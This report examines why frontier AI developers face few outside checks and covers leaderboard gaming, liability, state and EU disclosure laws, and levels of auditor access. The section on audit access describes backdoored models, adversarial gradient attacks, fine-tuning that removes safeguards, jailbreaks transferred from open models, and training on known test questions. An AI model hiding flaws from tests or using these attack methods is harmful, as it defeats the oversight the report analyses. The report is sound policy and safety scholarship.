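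Scientists also check each other's work by repeating it. To repeat the training of a frontier model, an outsider would need the code, the data and enough chips. In 2025 developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models on Stanford HAI's list and made it fully open for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights their largest models have, how much data they used or how long training took. According to the last figures companies published, leading models were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, in runs of more than 100 days.

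Money is only part of the obstacle to outside scrutiny. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training code and data for its Olmo models. One of them performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. A university still couldn't afford to retrain the largest models, but it could learn a lot from their code and data. Companies withhold them for commercial reasons, and sometimes for security.

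Since outsiders can't repeat the training, they rely heavily on test scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking. Visitors to the site type a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. The paper analyzed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

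"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there in one month before it released Llama 4. Choosing the best score inflates it even if every vote is honest. In a hypothetical case where 27 versions are equally good and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be real, but readers of the ranking can't tell how much.

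The score might not even be for the model that people can use. Meta got a high ranking with an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had adjusted for conversation, but released a different version to the public.

Large companies also got more of the Arena's data, which they could use for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than a third. When Singh and colleagues raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Much of that improvement may come from familiarity with the kind of question Arena visitors ask, rather than from greater general ability.

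Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena and began the study after noticing that its model appeared there less often than others. The Arena's organizers disputed some of the findings and defended private testing as a way for companies to learn which version people prefer. But the central point about choosing the best of many scores is simple statistics. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently, much as American law now requires drug companies to report failed trials.

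A case from mathematics shows how outsiders can check a result when the evidence is public. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed by computer both the proof and a shorter version of 76,000 lines, as he reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

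None of these people needed access to the model. They had to confirm that the statement written in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis and run the checking program. How Claude had found the argument and how many attempts had failed did not matter, because the proof was all the evidence. Unlike a proof, a safety claim also covers answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, and the best evidence for it, including the failed tests, is inside the company.

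Frontier models escape peer review and replication, but it is doubtful that this explains the lack of stronger checks. Journals missed most of the failed antidepressant trials, and the FDA knew about them only because the law required companies to hand over the results. Better peer review of AI would be useful, but it wouldn't have given anyone the power to make companies hand over their results.

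### No permission needed, and unclear liability

No US federal statute required developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government, but not to get approval. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Even the European Union's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, does not require developers to get a license.

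Companies needed no permission because no law required it, which is certainly true but mostly describes the gap again. The state of liability law explains more, because the threat of lawsuits can push a company to seek outside checks even when no regulator does. American nuclear plants, for example, try to get good grades from their industry's inspectors partly because bad ones can raise their insurance premiums.

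American courts usually decide whether a company was negligent by asking what a reasonable company would have done, and following industry custom is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat owner for not fitting working radio receivers, even though most owners didn't fit them either. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo that a storm warning could have saved. The judge, Learned Hand, later wrote a formula for this idea, in which a company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*.

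The law is unsettled for frontier models because the formula depends on how much an outside audit would reduce the chance of a disaster, which nobody can currently say. If a $5 million audit reduced the chance of a $10 billion disaster by one in 1,000, the expected saving would be $10 million and skipping the audit would look negligent. If it reduced the chance by one in 10,000, the expected saving would be only $1 million and skipping it would look reasonable.

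It is also unclear when a developer is liable for what a criminal does with its model. A nuclear operator that neglects security remains liable for harm caused by intruders, and Kierans and colleagues argue that AI developers should bear similar responsibility. They also think that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk guidelines from the US standards agency NIST, already have some legal force, because a court could treat them as evidence of reasonable practice. A developer that ignored them would be taking a legal risk without knowing how large it was.

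Europe considered making such lawsuits easier. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission abandoned it in early 2025. A broader directive that treats software as a product did pass, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law.

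Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have responded to the uncertainty by excluding harms from AI altogether. An insurer that won't cover a risk has no reason to inspect it, so the developer loses one possible outside critic. Unclear liability could plausibly have reduced scrutiny this way, but the evidence is limited to legal reasoning and a few decisions by insurers. Nobody has shown that developers would have invited auditors in if the law had been clearer. A company that expects to be sued might also keep fewer records of its doubts.

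### No disaster has forced the issue

Brundage and colleagues point out that oversight of other technologies often began only after major disasters. A poisonous elixir led to safety review of new drugs after 1937, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led the nuclear industry to set up its own plant inspections. On this view, frontier AI has escaped strict regulation because it hasn't yet killed many people in a way that everyone can trace to a model.

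The pattern has exceptions. Congress required licenses for private reactors in 1954, before the country had any commercial ones. The government had developed the technology for weapons and had never let private companies use it freely. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms. The following year the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded, although no accident had occurred. In both cases the government controlled something the work required, either nuclear material or grant money. It had no similar control over companies training AI with private capital.

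The examples that support the pattern may also mislead, because people remember the disasters that produced laws better than the ones that didn't. Testing the idea properly would require comparing how soon and how strictly governments regulated technologies with and without disasters.

Governments have started to act on AI without waiting for a catastrophe. The European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed laws on frontier models in 2025. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. These measures are weaker or less permanent than drug licensing, so it may still take a disaster to produce rules that strict, though for now this is a guess.

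### Expertise and the fear of falling behind

When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few officials anywhere had worked on a large language model. Most people with that experience were at companies that could pay them much more than governments could. When nuclear regulation began, by contrast, the government employed many of the leading experts. A regulator without expertise can hardly judge a safety case and may not know what to ask for.

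Governments' lack of expertise was a real obstacle, but after 2023 it was partly a choice, because they could hire experts when they decided to. In 2023 Britain gave £100 million to a new taskforce, which became the AI Security Institute, and recruited researchers from leading AI companies. The US center that does similar work has a far smaller budget, although America has a much larger economy and most of the leading developers.

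Licensing briefly seemed politically possible. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested to a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. By then many politicians were also describing AI mainly as a race with China.

California came closest to imposing outside checks before that change was complete. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

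- write a safety plan before training and be able to shut the model down
- hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage.

The bill would have let developers judge for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release, rather than requiring a license. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Anthropic, after winning some amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Several members of Congress from California urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did on September 29, 2024.

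Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law that relies mainly on disclosure and doesn't require audits. His stated reasons for the veto had little to do with China. He did mention that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and opponents had warned him that some might leave. The veto message doesn't make clear how much that possibility affected his decision.

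In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Supporters said that fifty different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China. State officials from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Republican leaders tried to revive it late in the year through the annual defense bill, but failed.

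On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order with a similar purpose. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal money for broadband. The order also called for a national law to replace conflicting state ones, with exceptions for matters such as child safety. The task force began work in January 2026. A president can't repeal a state law, so California's and New York's would remain in force unless a court or Congress overrode them. But legislators in other states now had to consider that a new AI law might bring a lawsuit and cost their state federal money.

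This is good evidence that fear of losing a race has helped prevent checks since 2025. That fear can't explain the years before, when developers built their first frontier models and hardly any legislator had proposed to license them. Competition also doesn't always prevent regulation. China has required public chatbots to pass a security assessment since 2023, largely to control political content, and its companies have stayed close behind the American leaders. Politicians may also use the race to argue for what companies wanted anyway. The companies that lobbied against SB 1047 had obvious commercial reasons to do so, and we can't separate their influence from sincere worry about China using the public record.

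### Which causes the record supports

The best-documented cause is the move of research into companies, which several independent measures confirm. This move left outsiders without the computers, data and models they needed to check the work uninvited. It is equally certain that no law required developers to be licensed. Together, these two causes explain most of what developers were able to do, but they don't explain why legislators left things that way.

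The federal campaign against state laws provides the only direct evidence of why frontier AI developed without these checks. That evidence consists of bills, votes and an executive order whose supporters cited the race with China as a reason, though lobbying may have mattered as much as that race. Scarce expertise and unclear liability plausibly contributed, but nobody has measured their effects. The idea that strict rules come only after a disaster is conjecture based on a handful of memorable cases. Private funding looks like the weakest explanation, since companies with public shareholders were no more open about safety, and Anthropic's filing was written for prospective shareholders.

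## What AI companies disclose, and what the law makes them publish

Before 2026, no American law made AI developers publish their safety tests. The public learned about the dangers of a frontier model mostly from documents that the developer chose to write. California and the European Union now require some of these documents, but the developer still writes them and picks most of the tests.

### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

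A system card, also called a model card, describes a model's intended uses and reports its scores on capability tests, how often it produces harmful answers, and the results of tests for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. It may also name outsiders who tested the model.

Cards vary in how much space they give each subject. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's card for its o3 and o4-mini models had about 31 pages, with 16 on severe risks and five on outside evaluations. Another company's card, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had about 14 pages, with only one on severe risks. Page counts are a crude measure, but one page is hardly enough to explain a single experiment.

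Long cards can have gaps too. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of cards and reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, argues that a reader should be able to trace each step from a measured behavior to a claim about safety, then to the safeguards and the risk that remains. Suppose a company reports that its model answered 62% of a set of virology questions correctly and concludes that the model is below the company's danger threshold. To check that conclusion, the reader needs to know what score would have crossed the threshold, how hard the testers tried to get good answers, and whether they tested the version on sale.

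A safety framework applies to all of a company's models and consists largely of if-then promises. For example, a company may promise to add certain safeguards before release if a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear account of who makes the decisions. A company can easily ignore its threshold if nobody has the specific job of stopping a release.

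A risk report is a developer's argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, given their abilities, their behavior and the safeguards around them. It can cover models that only the company's staff use. It is the closest thing in AI to a nuclear plant's safety analysis report, but the company doesn't need a regulator to accept it before going ahead. The public version may omit security and monitoring details that would help an attacker, but readers need some of those details to judge the argument. Outside groups have reviewed a few of these reports.

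### Cards that came late or never

Leading developers promised the Biden White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not publish its safety results until weeks later, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts. Until then, outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all. Google called the release a "preview" and said it would publish a detailed report once the model was generally available. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

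In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests, and its representatives did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether a system card existed. The company posted a system card in August, along with a new safety policy. Drew writes in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI broke this policy almost immediately by releasing a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

Google faced another dispute in February 2026, when it updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When Model Republic asked about these evaluations for *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the earlier evaluations still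 applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further safety tests before the launch.

In several of these cases the company could argue that it had kept its promise, because it had worded the promise itself and could decide what counted as a significant model, a release or a material increase.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of what companies disclose is an index that researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities started in 2023. It covers foundation models, which people can adapt to many tasks. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards; and 36 concern its use after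 release.

The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. The team prepared reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, by searching public documents with some help from an AI agent. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, 1,300 decisions in all, and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points.

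Even so, the average score was only 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

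| Subject | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and content of the training data | 15% |
| How much people use the model, and for what | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Who uses the model, and its effects | 29% |
| Where the training data came from | 31% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Abilities | 40% |
| How the company releases and updates the model | 69% |

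Companies disclosed more about what their models could do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only three companies reported how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability scores help to sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone suing the company.

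Outsiders could check little of what the companies did report. Only IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the questions in its capability tests. This matters because a model trained on the answers can score well without having the capability being tested.

The fall from 58 to about 41 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers rewrote most of the index. They kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones, and adapted the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

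The 2025 index also included four new companies, Alibaba (which scored 26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. In 2024, every company in the index wrote its own report, often revealing things it had never published before.

Companies became less open in some ways, however. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing power, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

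A high score also does not mean that a model is safe or that the company's statements are true. IBM earned its 95 for Granite 3.3, and it put the total cost of a small Granite 3 model at only $10 million. Frontier companies have more secrets that rivals would want. The team had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Those scores predate the first American law requiring frontier developers to publish safety information.

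### What three laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a little over a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. New York passed its RAISE Act in December 2025 and then rewrote it to resemble California's law. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. The EU's AI Act requires less disclosure to the public than the state laws do, but more to the regulator.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: amended RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
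|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with more duties if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Almost exactly the same | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful |
| What they must publish | A safety framework (large developers) and a report on each new model | The same | A summary of the training data |
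| What goes only to the government | Summaries of risks from internal use | The same, plus details of ownership and contacts | Technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessments |
| What they may withhold from the public | Trade secrets and details that would endanger security or public safety | The same | Trade secrets, within limits |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

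*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the full text of SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects the model's weights, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of internal use. The law does not set the thresholds or specify which tests to run.

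When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. It could apparently comply by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved. But the duty applies as soon as outsiders can use the model, so a company could probably no longer excuse a late card by calling a public release a preview.

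The required assessments cover only catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of separate users would not qualify. Developers may remove sensitive details before publishing, but they must explain the cuts as far as they safely can and keep the originals for five years.

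SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue for the fine, which applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers therefore face no fine under the law for ignoring their duties.

New York's law has the same core requirements, but its regulator will have more power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a new office in the state's financial regulator will enforce the law and can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office before they develop or offer a frontier model in New York, renew the registration every two years, and help pay the office's costs. They also have much less time than in California to report serious incidents.

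The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a model on, but not their risk assessments. The European Commission can demand documents, test models itself and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for one violation.

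The first results in Europe were poor. Days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most of the training summaries it had found earned about a C for transparency and a C-minus or D for usefulness. The official template includes a question about which websites the developer copied, and no company had named any. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab counts Sol's summary as missing but concedes that OpenAI might not need one if Sol is only a modified version of Luna. It found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

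The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Because the office can demand documents, it can at least compare them with the public summary.

### SB 53 in its first year

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, recommended a policy of "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows it. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain that the state is meant to trust companies to design their own safety measures and publish the evidence for them, and public bodies are meant to check the claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

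So far, SB 53 has relied more on trusting companies than on checking them. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to find out whether companies comply, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and suspicion. The law's text supports this objection, since it protects employees who report dangers but gives no state agency the right to inspect a company or test a model. Ziosi and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs more capacity for evaluating models.

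The Carnegie study also lists basic decisions that California still has to make, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Coverage is hard to settle because it depends on how much computing power a company used for training, and only IBM and Writer disclosed that figure in the 2025 Transparency Index. The state may therefore have to ask a developer whether the law applies to it. Since finishing work on the study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Another of its writers now works at the California agency that receives the companies' confidential reports.

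In February 2026, a watchdog group made the first accusation under SB 53, claiming that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in breach of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The attorney general could now take the company to court over such a breach, which would have had no legal consequences a year earlier, but the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation.

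Making promises enforceable may also lead companies to promise less. Anthropic now has a framework for complying with SB 53 and similar laws, and a separate voluntary policy that can go further. It could break the voluntary policy without violating its legal duty to follow the compliance framework, although a misleading statement about either could still be illegal. Brookings, a think tank, notes that much of SB 53 writes into law what the major companies already claimed to do. That makes it harder for a less careful competitor to do nothing, but does little to raise the standard for the major companies.

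A court might still strike down laws of this kind. xAI has sued to block a separate California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj, who followed the case for the Institute for Law & AI, the company argues that the law violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and forcing it to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing. If xAI won on the free-speech argument, other companies could try the same argument against SB 53.

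### Disclosure as a first step

People who disagree about how strictly to regulate AI often agree on disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. If a legislature required a particular test for biological risk, the test might be useless within a year. When every developer has to publish its methods instead, experts can compare them, and lawmakers can see which ones work before requiring any. Singer and Phillips-Robins support California's SB 53 partly because it generates this kind of evidence (*California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, 2025).

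Outside experts can also find mistakes that a company has missed, and Transformer cites OpenAI's o1-preview model as an example. OpenAI published the multiple-choice tests it had used as a stand-in for biological risk, and an independent analyst concluded that they couldn't show whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of high risk. The analyst could find this weakness because OpenAI disclosed more than most companies do, and a company that published only its conclusion would have avoided the criticism.

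This example also shows the main weakness of disclosure, which is that the company chooses which tests to run and describe. The analyst could criticize only the tests that OpenAI had reported, and a company can mislead readers through that choice even if every statement it makes is true. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher, told Transformer that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework."

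Suppose a model can break into a certain kind of computer system once in every 20 attempts. If the company tries once, there is a 95% chance that it can truthfully report that the model failed. But a criminal who tries 100 times has a more than 99% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A reader who sees only "the model failed our test" will badly underestimate the danger. A company could get the same reassuring result by giving the model poor instructions, denying it tools that a criminal would have, or leaving out the one test that went badly.

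SB 53 offers some protection. It forbids misleading statements as well as false ones, and it requires large developers to summarize the results of assessments they carry out under their frameworks, so a company that hid a bad result from one of those assessments would be breaking the law. It would have more freedom with informal tests outside the framework, and with choices that affect how hard a test is, such as the number of attempts. To enforce the law, the attorney general would also have to learn that the hidden result existed.

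### Registering tests in advance

Drug companies must name a trial's main outcome in a public registry near the start, which makes it harder to hide or rewrite a disappointing result. The nearest equivalent in AI law is weaker. SB 53 requires a company to publish a framework that describes its danger thresholds, but the framework covers all of the company's models and need not list the tests for any of them. The company can also change the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer could apparently see a worrying result, raise its threshold and release the model before explaining the change, though the public explanation might embarrass it.

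To register a safety test properly, a developer would have to record several things before running it:

- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards will be on
- the tasks, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use
- the result that would count as crossing the threshold
- what the company will do if that happens.

The company would then have to report every registered test, including any it abandoned. Researchers could still explore the model freely, as drug researchers do with their data, but the company would have to label those findings exploratory. In the hacking example, it would have to commit in advance to one attempt or 100, and outsiders could object that one was too few.

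Some of the drug registry's methods would not work for AI models. A drug stays the same during a trial, but a developer may change a model every few days and might have to repeat the registered tests on the version it releases. Tasks published in advance might end up in the training data, which could spoil the tests, and some biology questions could help an attacker. The developer could instead give the full plan to a regulator and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Anyone who later saw the plan could recompute the hash and confirm that the developer had not altered the plan.

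Enforcement would be harder than the technical problems. Many drug trial sponsors report results late or never despite the threat of large fines, and companies report most reliably when they need the FDA's permission to sell a drug. AI developers need no such permission in California or New York, so a registry there would depend on fines and on someone checking for missing results. New York's new office might be able to require registration under its rulemaking power, but it will not start enforcing the law until January 2027.

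## What outside researchers are allowed to examine

Even if developers registered their safety tests in advance, they would still run the tests themselves. Outside researchers can run their own tests, but what they learn depends on how much of the system they can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses terms from software testing for the main degrees of access to a model.

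| Access | What the researcher gets | A question it can answer | A question it can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to anything she types | Does the chatbot give dangerous instructions if someone asks in Zulu? | When it refuses, does the model lack the knowledge, or did a filter block the answer? |
| Gray-box | The answers plus some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | When the model refused, how close did it come to answering? | How much retraining would a thief need to remove the refusals? |
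| White-box | The weights and everything the model computes, with freedom to retrain a copy | How much retraining would a thief need to remove the refusals? | Did managers see a worrying test result and release the model anyway? |

Even a little internal information can save researchers a lot of work. Suppose a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 times. By the rule of three, a researcher who sees only the answers would have to ask about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing it comply. If she can also see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, she might learn from a single refusal that it had a one-in-1,000 chance of starting with "Sure".

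### The case against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can find failures but can't show that there are none. There are so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until someone types a particular phrase, which testers who don't know it will probably never do. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation often doesn't match how the model reached it.

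White-box access makes searching for failures much more efficient. To fool an image-recognition model, a researcher changes the pixels slightly until the model misreads the picture. The gradient measures how much a small change to each pixel value would push the model toward the mistake. A researcher who has the weights can compute the whole gradient at once. Otherwise, she could estimate it by changing one value at a time, but a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Better methods need fewer queries but still only approximate the gradient. Text is harder to attack this way because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, though researchers have found partial solutions.

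A researcher with white-box access can also retrain the model. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost completely removed a model's safety measures. Black-box tests of the same model might have shown only that it refused harmful requests.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that looking inside a model can provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot flatters users by giving conservatives and liberals different answers. She could train a simple program to guess a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program does no better than chance, the model probably isn't using that information. But the program might also fail because it was poorly built. The researchers acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody had worked out how to analyze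 a large model thoroughly.

There is also a good case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. The same methods work on any model, and the developer risks less than by sharing the internals. Outsiders can also get some of the benefits of white-box research without anyone's permission. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using models with downloadable weights, then tried them on the closed models. However, if such an attack fails, one developed directly on the closed model might still succeed.

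Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access. The paper's technical argument is still convincing, because anyone with the weights can run every black-box test and many others. It is harder to say how often the extra information justifies the extra risk.

Access had improved only slightly by December 2025. Brundage, Casper and colleagues found that most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, often the same as any customer's. Gray-box and white-box access remained rare. A few government institutes had tried deeper access, including to models' written reasoning and companies' internal documents, and METR had reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports.

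### Records, computing logs and staff

Some important evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to information about how a company built and used its model, such as the training data, code and internal test results. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets found images of child abuse that others had overlooked. With a company's own training data, outside researchers could also check whether it included the questions in a safety test. Internal test results would let them concentrate on dangers the company had missed.

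Brundage and colleagues would add incident reports, meeting notes, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Suppose a company's policy requires a safety team to approve each release. Examining the model can't show whether the team approved its release, but dated messages and interviews with the people who wrote them might. Interviews may also uncover doubts that nobody wrote down, though employees may be reluctant to criticize their employer.

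Computing logs could help auditors find a model that a company hasn't disclosed. For example, a hypothetical developer with 20,000 chips has 48 million chip-hours available over 100 days. If the training runs, experiments and customer services it reports account for 40 million, an auditor would ask whether the remaining 8 million were idle time, failed runs or an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues warn that this kind of accounting is technically difficult, and they expect auditors in less thorough audits to rely on what the company tells them.

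A company could still leave out the most damaging documents. Auditors can reduce this risk by choosing records at random and comparing what the company says privately with what it has published. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal of access against the company, as financial auditors already can.

### Obstacles for independent academics

Most academics have no access to internal records and test the public product on the developer's terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of the research needed to find safety flaws. A researcher who tries to get around a model's safeguards is usually breaking the same rule as a criminal who does so, and the company can close her account, which she may also need for the rest of her work.

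Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, after he investigated whether its image generator was copying existing work. He got no warning or explanation. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and bans on his credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

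This is good evidence that companies have banned researchers, but not of how often they do it. Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the details to protect people's identities, and they relied partly on informal conversations with colleagues. They also noted that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, but their sample left out anyone who had been too worried to start this kind of research.

The legal risk comes mainly from two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorization, and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who manipulates a chatbot with prompts. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI argued that the newspaper had hacked its product to produce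 evidence. A university researcher could hardly afford to fight such an argument in court.

Fear of bans and lawsuits can distort research even if no one is punished. Longpre and colleagues say researchers might choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share a serious finding only with close contacts because they don't know what they may publish.

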